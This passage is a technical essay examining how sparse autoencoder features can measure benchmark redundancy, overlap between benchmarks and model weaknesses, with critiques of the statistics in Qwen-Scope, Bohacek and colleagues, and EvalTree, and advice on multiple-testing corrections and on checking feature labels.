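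For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, the researchers used the same model and looked for pairs of features that almost never fire on the same question. One pair, "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict", suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis, and another suggested the Arab Spring. A keyword search and manual review found no MMLU question on either. But the dictionary has over 159,000 features, which form more than 12 billion pairs, and most of these probably never fire together on any question. Someone still has to judge which pairs are topics the test should include, and a historian could probably name missing topics without an SAE.

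### Measuring redundancy within a benchmark

*Qwen-Scope* ignores how strongly features fire and records only which ones are active at an item's last token. If $F(x_i)$ is the set of active features for item $x_i$, the benchmark's footprint is the set of features that fire on at least one item:

$$F(\mathcal D) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)$$

The Qwen Team use footprints to estimate how repetitive a benchmark is. Their example pairs a GSM8K problem about what percentage of someone's spools of thread are blue with a MATH problem about what percentage of someone's socks are red. A model that can solve one can nearly always solve the other, so adding the second problem does little to help rank models.

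Researchers can measure this redundancy from the models' scores. They draw a random subset of $n$ items, rank the models on it, and compare that ranking with the one from the full benchmark of $N$ items. *Qwen-Scope* compares them using Kendall's $\tau$. When there are no ties, $(\tau+1)/2$ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, so $\tau = 0.9$ means the rankings agree on 95% of pairs. Averaging $\tau$ over many random subsets of each size, and then over all sizes from 1 to $N$, gives the benchmark's ranking-based redundancy. The value is high if a few items are enough to recover the full ranking. The drawback is that researchers must first run every model on the full benchmark.

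The Qwen Team's cheaper measure replaces rankings with features. Let $c_n$ be the share of the footprint that $n$ random items cover on average. The average of $c_n$ over all sizes would be the direct equivalent of the ranking measure, but it ignores how many features there are. Suppose two benchmarks have the same number of items and coverage grows in a straight line in both. Their averages are then equal, even if one has 1,000 features and the other has 2,000. To give the more varied benchmark a lower score, the Qwen Team multiply the average by $N/|F(\mathcal D)|$, the number of items per distinct feature. The $N$ cancels, which leaves:

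$$\hat R(\mathcal D) = \frac{1}{|F(\mathcal D)|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

Two invented benchmarks of three items each illustrate the calculation. In the first, the items activate features {1,2}, {1,2} and {1,3}. Any single item covers two of the three features. Two items cover two-thirds of the footprint if they are the identical ones and all of it otherwise, which averages 8/9. All three items cover the whole footprint, so the redundancy is $(2/3 + 8/9 + 1)/3$, or about 0.85. In the second, the items activate {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, which don't overlap, so the redundancy is $(2/6 + 4/6 + 1)/6$, or about 0.33.

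The sum can be worked out exactly. If feature $j$ fires on $m_j$ of the $N$ items, then:

$$\hat R(\mathcal D) = \frac{N+1}{|F(\mathcal D)|}\times \operatorname{mean}_j\!\left(\frac{m_j}{m_j+1}\right)$$

The mean is 1/2 if every feature fires on a single item, and it approaches 1 if every feature fires on many. The shape of the coverage curve can therefore change the score by at most a factor of two. The remaining variation comes from the ratio of items to distinct features, which tends to rise with a benchmark's size because later items mostly activate features that earlier items already activated.

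### Does feature redundancy predict ranking redundancy?

To test the measure, the Qwen Team evaluated 26 pretraining checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) that differed in training steps and data mixture. They calculated both kinds of redundancy for 17 benchmarks of knowledge, maths, code, multilingual understanding and in-context reasoning. The Spearman rank correlation between the two kinds was about 0.85.

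Benchmark size could account for part of this correlation because ranking-based redundancy also tends to rise with size. For example, 5% of the 26,529 questions in SuperGPQA, a large test of graduate-level knowledge, is about 1,300 questions, or as many as in all of GSM8K. A small fraction of a large benchmark can therefore rank models quite well. Size can't be the whole explanation, because *Qwen-Scope* reports that GSM8K was more redundant than MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000 items, and that SuperGPQA's redundancy was relatively low. But it doesn't report how well the number of items alone would predict ranking-based redundancy, or compare features with ordinary text embeddings. Without these comparisons, which would be easy to run, it's hard to tell how much the SAE contributes.

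With only seventeen benchmarks, a correlation of 0.85 also has a wide 95% interval, roughly 0.6 to 0.95 by a standard approximation. The true uncertainty is probably larger because several of the benchmarks are related. MMLU-Redux is a re-checked subset of MMLU, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and MMMLU is a translation.

Other research also suggests that popular benchmarks contain many interchangeable items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and cites evidence that fewer than 20% of the items in GSM8K or MMLU can give results close to those of the full set. Many of the methods it covers choose items by their content, for example by grouping similar texts. These methods need little computation, but items that look different in text or embedding space may still test similar abilities. Features could have the same weakness,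 since the thread problem and the socks problem will look like tests of separate skills if they activate different features.

Other methods choose items by how earlier models answered them. Ling and colleagues explain that this can allow smaller subsets or more accurate estimates, but it requires many full evaluations unless the results are already public. When new models are much better than the earlier ones, the advantage can also shrink so much that random sampling is competitive. Feature redundancy seems most useful as a rough guide to how much smaller a benchmark could be when no models have been tested on it yet.

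The Qwen Team note that repeated items can reduce the variance of a score and help ensure broad coverage of a domain, so an auditor shouldn't treat redundancy as a defect. Repetition is especially useful for finding weak spots, since a model could fail one percentage problem by accident but not 40 out of 50.

### Overlap between benchmarks

To compare benchmark $A$ with benchmark $B$, *Qwen-Scope* calculates the share of $A$'s footprint that also lies in $B$'s:

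$$\text{share of } A \text{ covered by } B = \frac{|F(A)\cap F(B)|}{|F(A)|}$$

MATH's footprint contains 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K's footprint contains 10% of MATH's. The Qwen Team conclude that competition maths largely includes elementary maths but not the other way round. Both percentages describe the same shared features, so $0.63\,|F(\text{GSM8K})| = 0.10\,|F(\text{MATH})|$, and MATH's footprint must be about 6.3 times as large as GSM8K's.

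Some of this difference comes from the number of problems. MATH's standard test set has 5,000 and GSM8K's has 1,319, although *Qwen-Scope* doesn't state how many MATH problems it used. If it used all 5,000 and we drew 1,319 of them at random, a feature that fires on only one problem would have a 26% chance of remaining in the footprint, and more common features would have a higher chance. The smaller set would therefore keep at least 26% of MATH's features on average, or about 1.7 times as many as GSM8K has. So the number of problems explains a factor of at most 3.8, and MATH does seem to activate a wider range of features.

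It is harder to tell how much of the 63% is due to size. A larger footprint tends to contain more of any other footprint, whatever the subject, and some features may fire at the end of almost any prompt. A useful baseline would be the share of GSM8K's features that appear in an equally large footprint from unrelated questions, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't report one. The percentage also depends on the denominator. Bohacek and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features two benchmarks share by the number that appear in either. On the *Qwen-Scope* figures, GSM8K and MATH would have a Jaccard similarity of about 9%.

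The Qwen Team then tested whether benchmarks with similar footprints also give models similar scores. They compared all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks. For each pair, they divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint, so that the order of the two benchmarks didn't matter. They also calculated the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores across models. Feature overlap and score correlation were correlated at 68.4% (Pearson) or 60.7% (Spearman).

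Score correlations can be misleading, because models with more training tend to improve on every benchmark at once. The Qwen Team therefore used MMLU scores as a stand-in for general ability and calculated partial correlations. With $r_{12}$ for the correlation between two benchmarks' scores, and $r_{1M}$ and $r_{2M}$ for their correlations with MMLU:

$$r_{12\mid M} = \frac{r_{12}-r_{1M}\,r_{2M}}{\sqrt{1-r_{1M}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{2M}^2}}$$

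Suppose, hypothetically, that two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.90 with each other and with MMLU. Their partial correlation, controlling for MMLU, is $(0.90-0.81)/0.19$, or about 0.47. If the correlation between them were 0.82 instead, the partial correlation would be only 0.05. In the actual data, the agreement with feature overlap rose to 75.5% (Pearson) or 71.3% (Spearman) after this correction.

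The rise is encouraging but hard to interpret. Each of the eight benchmarks appears in seven pairs, so the 28 pairs are far from independent. Partial correlations also magnify small errors. In the invented example, a difference of 0.08 became one of 0.42. Some of the agreement may be easy to get without an SAE. The Qwen Team found that three code benchmarks, EvalPlus, MBPP and MultiPL-E, formed a cluster, but a plain text comparison could have linked the last two, because MultiPL-E includes translations of MBPP problems into other programming languages.

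MMLU may also be an incomplete control. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models from many developers on 133 benchmarks. Among models scored on the same benchmarks, two factors explained over 90% of the variation in scores. A model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. If scores during pretraining have a similar structure, controlling for MMLU alone leaves a second broad factor that could make unrelated benchmarks look similar.

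### Whether to drop GSM8K

*Qwen-Scope* advises that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss in its ability to tell models apart, because MATH covers 63% of GSM8K's features. The evidence for this advice is weaker than the overlap figure suggests.

MATH's footprint is missing 37% of GSM8K's features. *Qwen-Scope* also reports that broad knowledge tests such as SuperGPQA cover 56% to 68% of the features of TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems. If MATH's overlap with GSM8K were enough reason to drop GSM8K, evaluators could drop TheoremQA too, but a general knowledge test is unlikely to fully replace it.

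A feature also counts as covered if it fires on a single item. A "calculating change from a purchase" feature might fire on 200 GSM8K problems and one MATH problem, and it would count as completely covered in the overlap. But an evaluator can't measure an ability with one problem. It would be better to count a feature as covered only if it fires on at least, say, 30 items, or to compare coverage scores, which reflect how often and how strongly features fire.

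Benchmarks can share features but differ greatly in difficulty. A percentage feature might fire both on a one-step word problem and on a competition problem that mentions a percentage in passing. The difference in difficulty matters most for weaker models. In runs by Bohacek and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B solved 5.3% of MATH problems and Mistral 7B solved 7.7%. Scores this low are weak evidence of how well either model handles elementary arithmetic, which GSM8K was designed to test.

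The advice also depends on where the data came from. The Qwen Team evaluated only pretraining checkpoints, so their results may not hold for chat-tuned models or models from other developers, which might have been trained much more on problems like those in one of the two benchmarks. The team read features only at the last token, so the 63% may also omit features that fired earlier in the problem. The evaluation section of *Qwen-Scope* also doesn't specify the model, layer or sparsity level used, any of which could change the percentage.

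The most direct test would be to rank a varied set of models with and without GSM8K, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't report one. A similar test on other benchmarks shows why average agreement between rankings isn't enough. *BenchScope* (2026) found that MMLU-Pro was the most redundant benchmark in a suite of six, with a correlation of 0.96 with BBH. Removing it changed the overall ranking very little (Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.946, so about 97% of model pairs kept their order), and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the model in first place fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A developer checking whether training is going well might accept these changes, but they could affect the decision of someone choosing the best model.

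Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that their results don't make any benchmark unnecessary. Even when a score is perfectly predictable, running the benchmark can still show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data before. If 20% of GSM8K's items are enough to give nearly the same results, an evaluator could compromise by running only those items, about 260 problems, and save most of the cost.

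## Finding where a model scores badly

Once the feature table includes the score column, an auditor can check which features go with wrong answers. A model gap is a feature whose items the model scores poorly on. Bohacek and colleagues find model gaps by splitting a benchmark's single accuracy figure into a score for each feature.

### An activation-weighted score

An auditor could simply take the model's accuracy on all items where a feature fires. But that would give an item where the feature barely registers as much influence as one where it fires strongly throughout. Bohacek and colleagues instead weight each item by the feature's activation. With $m_i$ for the model's mark on item $i$ (from 0 to 1) and $\tilde s_{c,i}$ for the feature's mean activation, as in the coverage score, the score on benchmark $b$ is:

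$$\chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\tilde s_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde s_{c,i}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted like an accuracy. A feature that fires equally on every item has a score equal to the benchmark's ordinary accuracy, and a feature that never fires has no score.

In an invented example, a model gets marks of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four items, and a feature's activations on them are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0. The activations add up to 1 and the two correct items contribute 0.4, so the score is 0.4. Plain accuracy is 0.5, so the feature looks like a mild weakness. But the model got two of the three items on which the feature fires right, and the score is low only because the third carries 60% of the weight. A standard formula for the effective number of items, $(\sum_i \tilde s_{c,i})^2 / \sum_i \tilde s_{c,i}^2$, gives about 2.2 here. This number is worth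 storing beside each score, because a feature can fire on hundreds of items while its score depends mostly on a few.

Bohacek and colleagues score a feature across a suite by averaging its scores over the benchmarks in which it fires. As with coverage, each benchmark has equal weight, so if a model scored 80% on a feature's 200 items in one benchmark and failed its only item in another, the average would be 40%. For three of the models they analysed, they list only features that fire in at least five benchmarks and have at least 50 supporting items. This helps, but a feature could still have nearly all its items in one benchmark.

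They define a model gap as an average score below $e^{-5}$ (under 1%), the same cut-off they use for missing features. That cut-off makes little sense for accuracy, since the model would have to fail almost every item that activates the feature, in every benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B solved 42.7% of MATH in their runs, so few features that were tested on many items could score that low. Yet they count more than 8,000 gaps for Llama, about one in eight features in the dictionary. Perhaps most of these features fire on only a handful of items, or the count used a different cut-off. The features at the bottom of the ranking are therefore more informative than the number of gaps.

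### What the score found in Llama 3.1 8B

On the ten benchmarks from the coverage analysis, Llama's best features concerned coding, data handling and helpful phrasing. Examples include "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming" and "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". The worst fell into several groups:

| Theme | Example of a low-scoring feature |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" |
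| Time | "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions" |
| Letters in words | "Code examples and explanations of palindrome checking algorithms" |
| Arithmetic | "Mathematical addition operator in calculations" |
| Image editing | "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision" |
| Intuition | "The concept of grokking and deep intuitive understanding" |

Earlier work had anecdotally reported weaknesses with time, letters, arithmetic and image manipulation, and Bohacek and colleagues take the match with their results as support for the method. They present the weakness with intuition as a new finding. They also see agreeable behaviour at the top of the ranking and its opposites, such as refusing and setting boundaries, at the bottom.

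Qwen3-4B, analyzed with a different dictionary, gives the finding about time some further support. It scored poorly on "Time-related words" across the suite and on "dates" in MMLU. But its worst features also included "Punctuation" on MMLU and "prepositions" on SWE-Bench, which don't correspond to any obvious weakness. Language models have many known weaknesses, so almost any list of low-scoring features would include some matches. It would help to know what share of the lowest-ranked features match a known weakness, but the researchers give only examples.

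The labels also make the results sound more direct than they are. None of the ten benchmarks tests coding, so the "iteration" feature's high score must come from items that activated it for some other reason. None tests whether a model refuses requests, either. A low score for the refusal feature means that Llama did badly on questions whose text activates it, perhaps because some of them contain offensive stereotypes, and doesn't show that Llama is bad at refusing. The researchers looked into the image-editing features because Llama only processes text, and found that these features fired on image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials.

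### When hard questions look like a weakness

A feature can also score badly because it happens to fire on the hardest items. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this "hard-question confound" and leave correcting it to future work.

Suppose that half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 60%. Suppose also that the benchmark's writers tended to use formal wording in the hard questions, so a "formal wording" feature has 80% of its weight on hard items. If the wording makes no difference to the model, the feature's score is still:

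$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 42\%$$

This is 18 points below the overall accuracy. An auditor who trusted the ranking might conclude that the model struggles with formal English, and a developer might then collect formal text to train on, with no benefit.

The repair is to compare the feature's items with others of similar difficulty. Within the easy items, the formal ones score 90%, like the rest, and within the hard items they score 30%, like the rest. To get one number per feature, the auditor can subtract the score that difficulty alone predicts. With $w_{c,k}$ for the share of feature $c$'s weight in difficulty band $k$, and $a_k$ for the model's accuracy in that band:

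$$\text{adjusted score}_c = \chi_c - \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k$$

The formal-wording feature's adjusted score is $42 - 42 = 0$. A second invented feature, "elapsed time", has the same weights, but the model gets 70% of its easy items and 10% of its hard ones right. The feature's score is 22%, so its adjusted score is $22 - 42 = -20$ points, and it still looks like a weakness after the correction.

The difficulty bands have to come from other models' results. If the auditor called an item hard because the tested model failed it, accuracy would be 0% in the hard band and 100% in the easy band for every feature, and all the adjusted scores would be zero. A reasonable measure of difficulty is the share of other models of roughly similar strength that fail the item. However, this measure hides weaknesses that all the models share. If every model is bad at elapsed time, the elapsed-time questions all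 land in the hard band, and the tested model looks normal on them. So the adjusted score shows where a model is weaker than its peers, but the auditor still needs the raw score to find shared weaknesses.

Another way to hold difficulty fixed is to change the feature's content within a single item. Bohacek and colleagues did this for a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names", on which Qwen3-4B had scored poorly. They wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen3-4B was right 80% of the time without names and 30% with them.

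They call this direct evidence of a real weakness, but it comes from only one question. A difference at least as large as eight correct runs out of ten against three out of ten would arise by chance about 7% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The comparison is also between names and no names, so John and Mary might have caused the same drop. Running a few hundred logic questions with several sets of names would settle both points with little compute.

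### How stable the scores are

In the first of three robustness tests on the Llama results, Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items in every benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.014 for the model score and 0.025 for coverage. These figures are small partly because the runs share most of their items. For a simple average, dropping 20% of the items produces about half the variation of drawing a new sample, so the uncertainty in the model score is probably nearer 0.03. Both figures also describe the dictionary as a whole, and results for a feature that fires on ten items would vary much more than results for one that fires on a thousand.

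For the second test, they took the 100 best and 100 worst features and removed the 100 items most strongly associated with each group. Removing the items for the best features lowered the median feature score by 0.6% on average, and removing those for the worst raised it by 1.3%. The formula almost guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence for their conclusion that the method finds meaningful information about concepts. The best features score well because the model got their strongest items right, and removing correct answers lowers the scores of other features that fire on the same items. A more informative test would compare removing the best features' items with removing 100 random items that the model also got right.

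The third test compared the results with those from Gemma 2 2B's dictionary, and the two analyses agreed only on themes. Both put features for legal reasoning and code near the top and features for numbers and dates near the bottom. This makes the themes less likely to be quirks of one dictionary, but it doesn't show that the low-scoring ones are weaknesses, because both analyses used the same questions and Llama's scores on them. If the questions with dates are hard, date features will score poorly in any dictionary that has them. Dropping random items doesn't solve this problem either, since the remaining date questions are still hard.

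### Finding weaknesses from answers alone

Auditors can also look for a model's weak spots without examining its internals. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the test items, their reference answers and the model's scores. It sorts the items into a tree of skills and looks for branches where the model scores badly.

To build the tree, GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes a short phrase for the skill it requires, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". An embedding model turns the phrases into vectors, and a clustering algorithm splits them into two to ten groups, choosing the number that gives the cleanest separation. The algorithm then splits each group in the same way until only single items remain. Finally, GPT-4o mini works back up the tree and describes each group based on the descriptions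 of its subgroups.

The method next tests each group, from the top down, for accuracy significantly below a threshold that the user chooses. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fall below the threshold. Suppose a model does well on basic arithmetic operations but badly on abstract algebra. "Algebra" as a whole might have low accuracy, but the method would move down the tree and report abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of groups tested, which is an even bigger concern with tens of thousands of features.

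*EvalTree* checked its results more thoroughly than Bohacek and colleagues did. It found weaknesses on one part of a benchmark, then measured accuracy on held-out items that tested the same skills. Accuracy was lower on these items than on items matched to the weaknesses found by two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval, so *EvalTree* had located weak areas more precisely. It also simulated results for a model with ten known weaknesses. For most numbers of weaknesses listed, it recovered these better than either earlier method did at its best. In the most practical test, it trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic questions aimed at the model's weaknesses. Accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as with the same number of questions aimed at maths in general.

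*EvalTree* is also confounded by question difficulty, since a group may score badly because its items are hard for all models. When Bohacek and colleagues ran it on MATH for five models, the first weakness it listed for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B was a broad group of problems on functions, sequences and series. The two models come from different developers, so the group may just contain difficult problems. The same correction with difficulty bands would work here.

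A low score can also result from how answers are judged. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to people's votes in Chatbot Arena and found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to those that refused. Something similar may explain why "Password-related security discussions and requests" was among the features on which Llama scored worst in Bohacek and colleagues' own analysis of Chatbot Arena. An auditor should read some of the failed items before concluding that a low score reflects a weakness in the model.

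### How the methods compare

Bohacek and colleagues compare their method with *EvalTree* partly by the number of concepts, listing 16,000 or more for their own and 4 to 71 for *EvalTree*. The second range seems to be the number of different lists of weaknesses *EvalTree* produces as the threshold changes, and each list can contain many skills. This would explain why Gemma 2 2B has the lowest count. It failed nearly everywhere on MATH, and a model that does so gets much the same list at most thresholds. The tree itself has a description for every group and every item, so it contains far more than 71 descriptions.

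The two methods also identified different kinds of weakness. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, *EvalTree* reported weaknesses in polynomial roots, vector and matrix operations, and systems of linear equations. The lowest-scoring features were "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context", "multi-digit numbers" and "code blocks in C# with curly braces". A teacher could act on the *EvalTree* topics immediately, but the features are harder to interpret. They might reflect trouble with calculation across many topics, which a tree of topics would miss. The C# feature, however, may be responding to the braces in mathematical notation.

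Bohacek and colleagues also compared their results with two tools that test models by asking new questions. Garak is an open-source toolkit that probes models for safety and security failures. AutoDetect uses three language-model agents, one to break a task into skills, one to write questions that become more targeted as the model struggles, and one to mark the answers. Gemini matched each tool's categories to SAE features, so that the researchers could check whether both approaches found the same weak categories. Their counts work out as follows:

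| Tool and model | Weak according to the tool | Of these, weak according to features | Not weak according to the tool | Of these, weak according to features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Garak, Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| AutoDetect, Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 42 | 73 | 73 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 43 | 73 | 73 |

The feature method marked almost every category as weak. With AutoDetect's categories and Llama, it flagged 115 out of 116, including all 73 that AutoDetect had not flagged. The researchers emphasise that their method recovered 98% to 100% of the weaknesses found by the other tools, and they present the additional ones as gaps that those tools missed. But a method that flags everything will always recover what another method found, so these comparisons provide almost no evidence that the feature scores are accurate.

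The matching procedure probably caused this. A category seems to count as weak if any of its matched features is a gap. If one feature in eight is a gap and a category has 20 matched features, the chance that at least one is a gap is 93%, even if the matches are random. A fairer test would compare each category's average feature score with the model's accuracy on new questions in that category.

### What sparse features add and what they cost

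Features can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. Finding out why a model fails some items is this kind of discovery.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, for example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) asked GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete 300 sentences in which one person gives an object to another. The correct completion was the recipient's name, and the model got 79.7% right. The feature most associated with failure had a label about cryptographic keys, and it fired almost only when the object was "the keys". The model failed 42 of the 45 sentences with that object but only 19 of the other 255. The researchers had treated the eight objects as interchangeable and noticed the difference only during the analysis.

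*EvalTree* would probably have missed this, because all 300 sentences require the same skill and it prompts GPT-4o mini to leave the specifics of a question out of the skill description. Counting failures by object would have revealed the pattern, but only if someone had thought to do it. A benchmark of varied questions has far too many words and phrasings to check by hand, and the feature table already covers many of them.

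The features didn't make failure easier to predict, however. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained one classifier on the 100 features most associated with success or failure and another on the 768 numbers of the raw activation. Given a randomly chosen failed sentence and a randomly chosen successful one, the feature classifier assigned the failed sentence a higher risk of failure 92.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the raw-activation classifier. An auditor who only wants to know which items a model will fail can therefore use a linear probe on the raw activation, while the SAE adds labels that suggest why the model fails them.

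To get these labels, the auditor needs activations and a suitable dictionary, whereas *EvalTree* needs only the model's marked answers. The method takes little compute, but sorting through the results takes more work. Bohacek and colleagues needed Gemini to filter and group their lists, partly because the full dictionary includes poor-quality features and near-duplicates. Their method also misses anything the SAE has no feature for. If a model never learned to represent a concept, it may do very badly on questions about it without any feature getting a low score. *EvalTree* could still find this weakness, because GPT-4o mini reads the questions and solutions independently of the tested model.

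It therefore seems sensible to start with a skill tree and use features within it. If a model gets 40% of a group of geometry problems right, the auditor can look for features that separate its failures from its successes at the same difficulty. This keeps topic and difficulty roughly constant and leaves far fewer features to investigate.

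## Checking that a feature finding is real

An auditor who searches a feature table for differences between a model's failures and its successes will always find some, because among tens of thousands of features, a few will match the failures by chance. Others will have misleading labels, add nothing to what a simpler method shows, or appear in only one dictionary. It makes sense to do the easiest checks first, starting with the check for chance matches, which takes only arithmetic, and ending with ablation, which requires rerunning the model on the test.

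### Testing thousands of features at once

Suppose an auditor tests each of 65,536 features for a link with the score, and accepts a link if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. Even if no feature had a real link, about 3,277 would pass (0.05 × 65,536), and some of those are bound to have labels that sound like an explanation. Most of these chance links disappear when the auditor repeats the test on new items.

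The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 65,536, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The "keys" finding in GPT-2 small would pass easily, since the model failed nearly every sentence with that object. But features that fire on very few items can't pass. If a model scores 80%, the chance that it fails all eight items on which an unrelated feature fires is $0.2^8$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$. That is above the threshold, so no result on eight items is strong enough.

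A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that are false findings. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ features from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a link at least that strong arising by chance). It then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable share, and reports the first $k$ features. For example, with 65,536 features and $q$ at 10%, an auditor could report 200 features if the 200th p-value were 0.0003. About 20 of the 65,536 features would have p-values that low by chance, which is 10% of the 200.

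Both corrections test each feature separately, so they can't tell a feature that matters from one that merely fires on the same items. If a model struggles with percentages, features for the percent sign, for discounts and for interest rates may all pass. Model-X knockoffs deal with this by adding a synthetic copy of every feature. A copy has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but a random generator produces it without using the scores. The auditor fits one regression to the originals and copies together and compares the size of their coefficients:

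$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If feature $j$ adds nothing beyond the other features, it is interchangeable with its copy, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a threshold $t$, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features with values of $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number with values of $-t$ or lower. The knockoff+ rule finds the smallest $t$ that satisfies the following condition, and reports the $N_+(t)$ features:

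$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t)$$

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this to film reviews, with positive or negative sentiment in place of a test score. The features came from a dictionary of 32,768 for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The analysis kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. With $q$ at 10%, the rule selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or lower.

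Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because a feature can also be left off the list if a near-duplicate carries the same information or if the sample is too small. The 10% rate of false finds is an average over many repetitions, so this list could contain more than 13 of them. The rate also relies on copies drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whereas SAE features are never negative and usually zero. For example, one of the ten strongest features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences.

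The method also needs more items than features. Keeping only the 512 most active features discarded 98% of the dictionary, probably including many of the rare features that could reveal shortcuts.

For most audits, it seems simpler to search for features on half the items and test a short list on the other half. If the short list has 20 features, the Bonferroni threshold on the second half is 0.0025, and a feature that fires on a few dozen items can realistically reach it. Near-identical items should go in the same half, or a chance pattern will seem to replicate. None of these methods removes the hard-question confound, so the test on the second half should still compare items of similar difficulty.

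### Checking the label

A feature can have a real link with the score but still be mislabeled. Researchers often select features by comparing two sets of text, such as worked solutions and ordinary web text, and keeping the features that fire more on the solutions. But the two sets also differ in wording, so this method would select a feature that detects the word "therefore", which could then be mislabeled as a reasoning feature.

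Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features selected in this way track reasoning. They defined a genuine reasoning feature by three conditions:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning.
- It keeps firing when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic.

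Ma and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect sparse features to favor surface cues over the rest of what makes a text reasoning. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue with its own direction, such as the word "wait", while the rest varies from text to text over many directions. In an invented example, the cue has size 1, and the rest also has size 1 but is spread over 100 directions, so its size along each is about 0.1. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ subtracts 0.2 from every value and sets values below 0.2 to zero. The cue survives at 0.8. The theorem implies that at most 5.4% of the squared size of the rest survives, and a direct calculation gives about 1%. Because the theorem takes the dictionary as given and doesn't describe how an SAE learns one, Ma and colleagues present it only as a motivation for their experiments.

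The experiments covered six open models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families, in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. One dataset contained hard maths problems with detailed solutions, and the other questions from many fields with written-out reasoning. For each combination, the researchers compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 ordinary texts and kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in activation (the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation).

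They then took the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Some versions added three single tokens, and others added short phrases or included the words that usually came before the tokens. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which favours positive results. In the 14 combinations that used the three main models, 29% to 75% of features showed an effect of at least 0.5 standard deviations.

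For the features that didn't respond to inserted words, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to look for counterexamples to the label. Given texts that activated a feature, Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might detect. It then wrote texts that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once Gemini had found three counterexamples of each kind.

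None of the 248 features tested this way met the definition, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

The inserted words are strong evidence because they show directly that a few tokens can activate many of the features. The result of 0 out of 248 is harder to interpret, because Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement, and a persistent search might find a few exceptions to almost any label. Running the same procedure on features with simple, well-established labels, such as "text in Croatian", would show how often it rejects a good label. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many features, or that one feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning.

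An auditor can adapt both tests to a single finding. For example, a feature labelled "longest option" might detect the word "because", if long options tend to include an explanation. To check, the auditor can add "because" to short options and rewrite long options without it. If the feature activates on the word regardless of the option's length, the label is wrong, or at least too broad.

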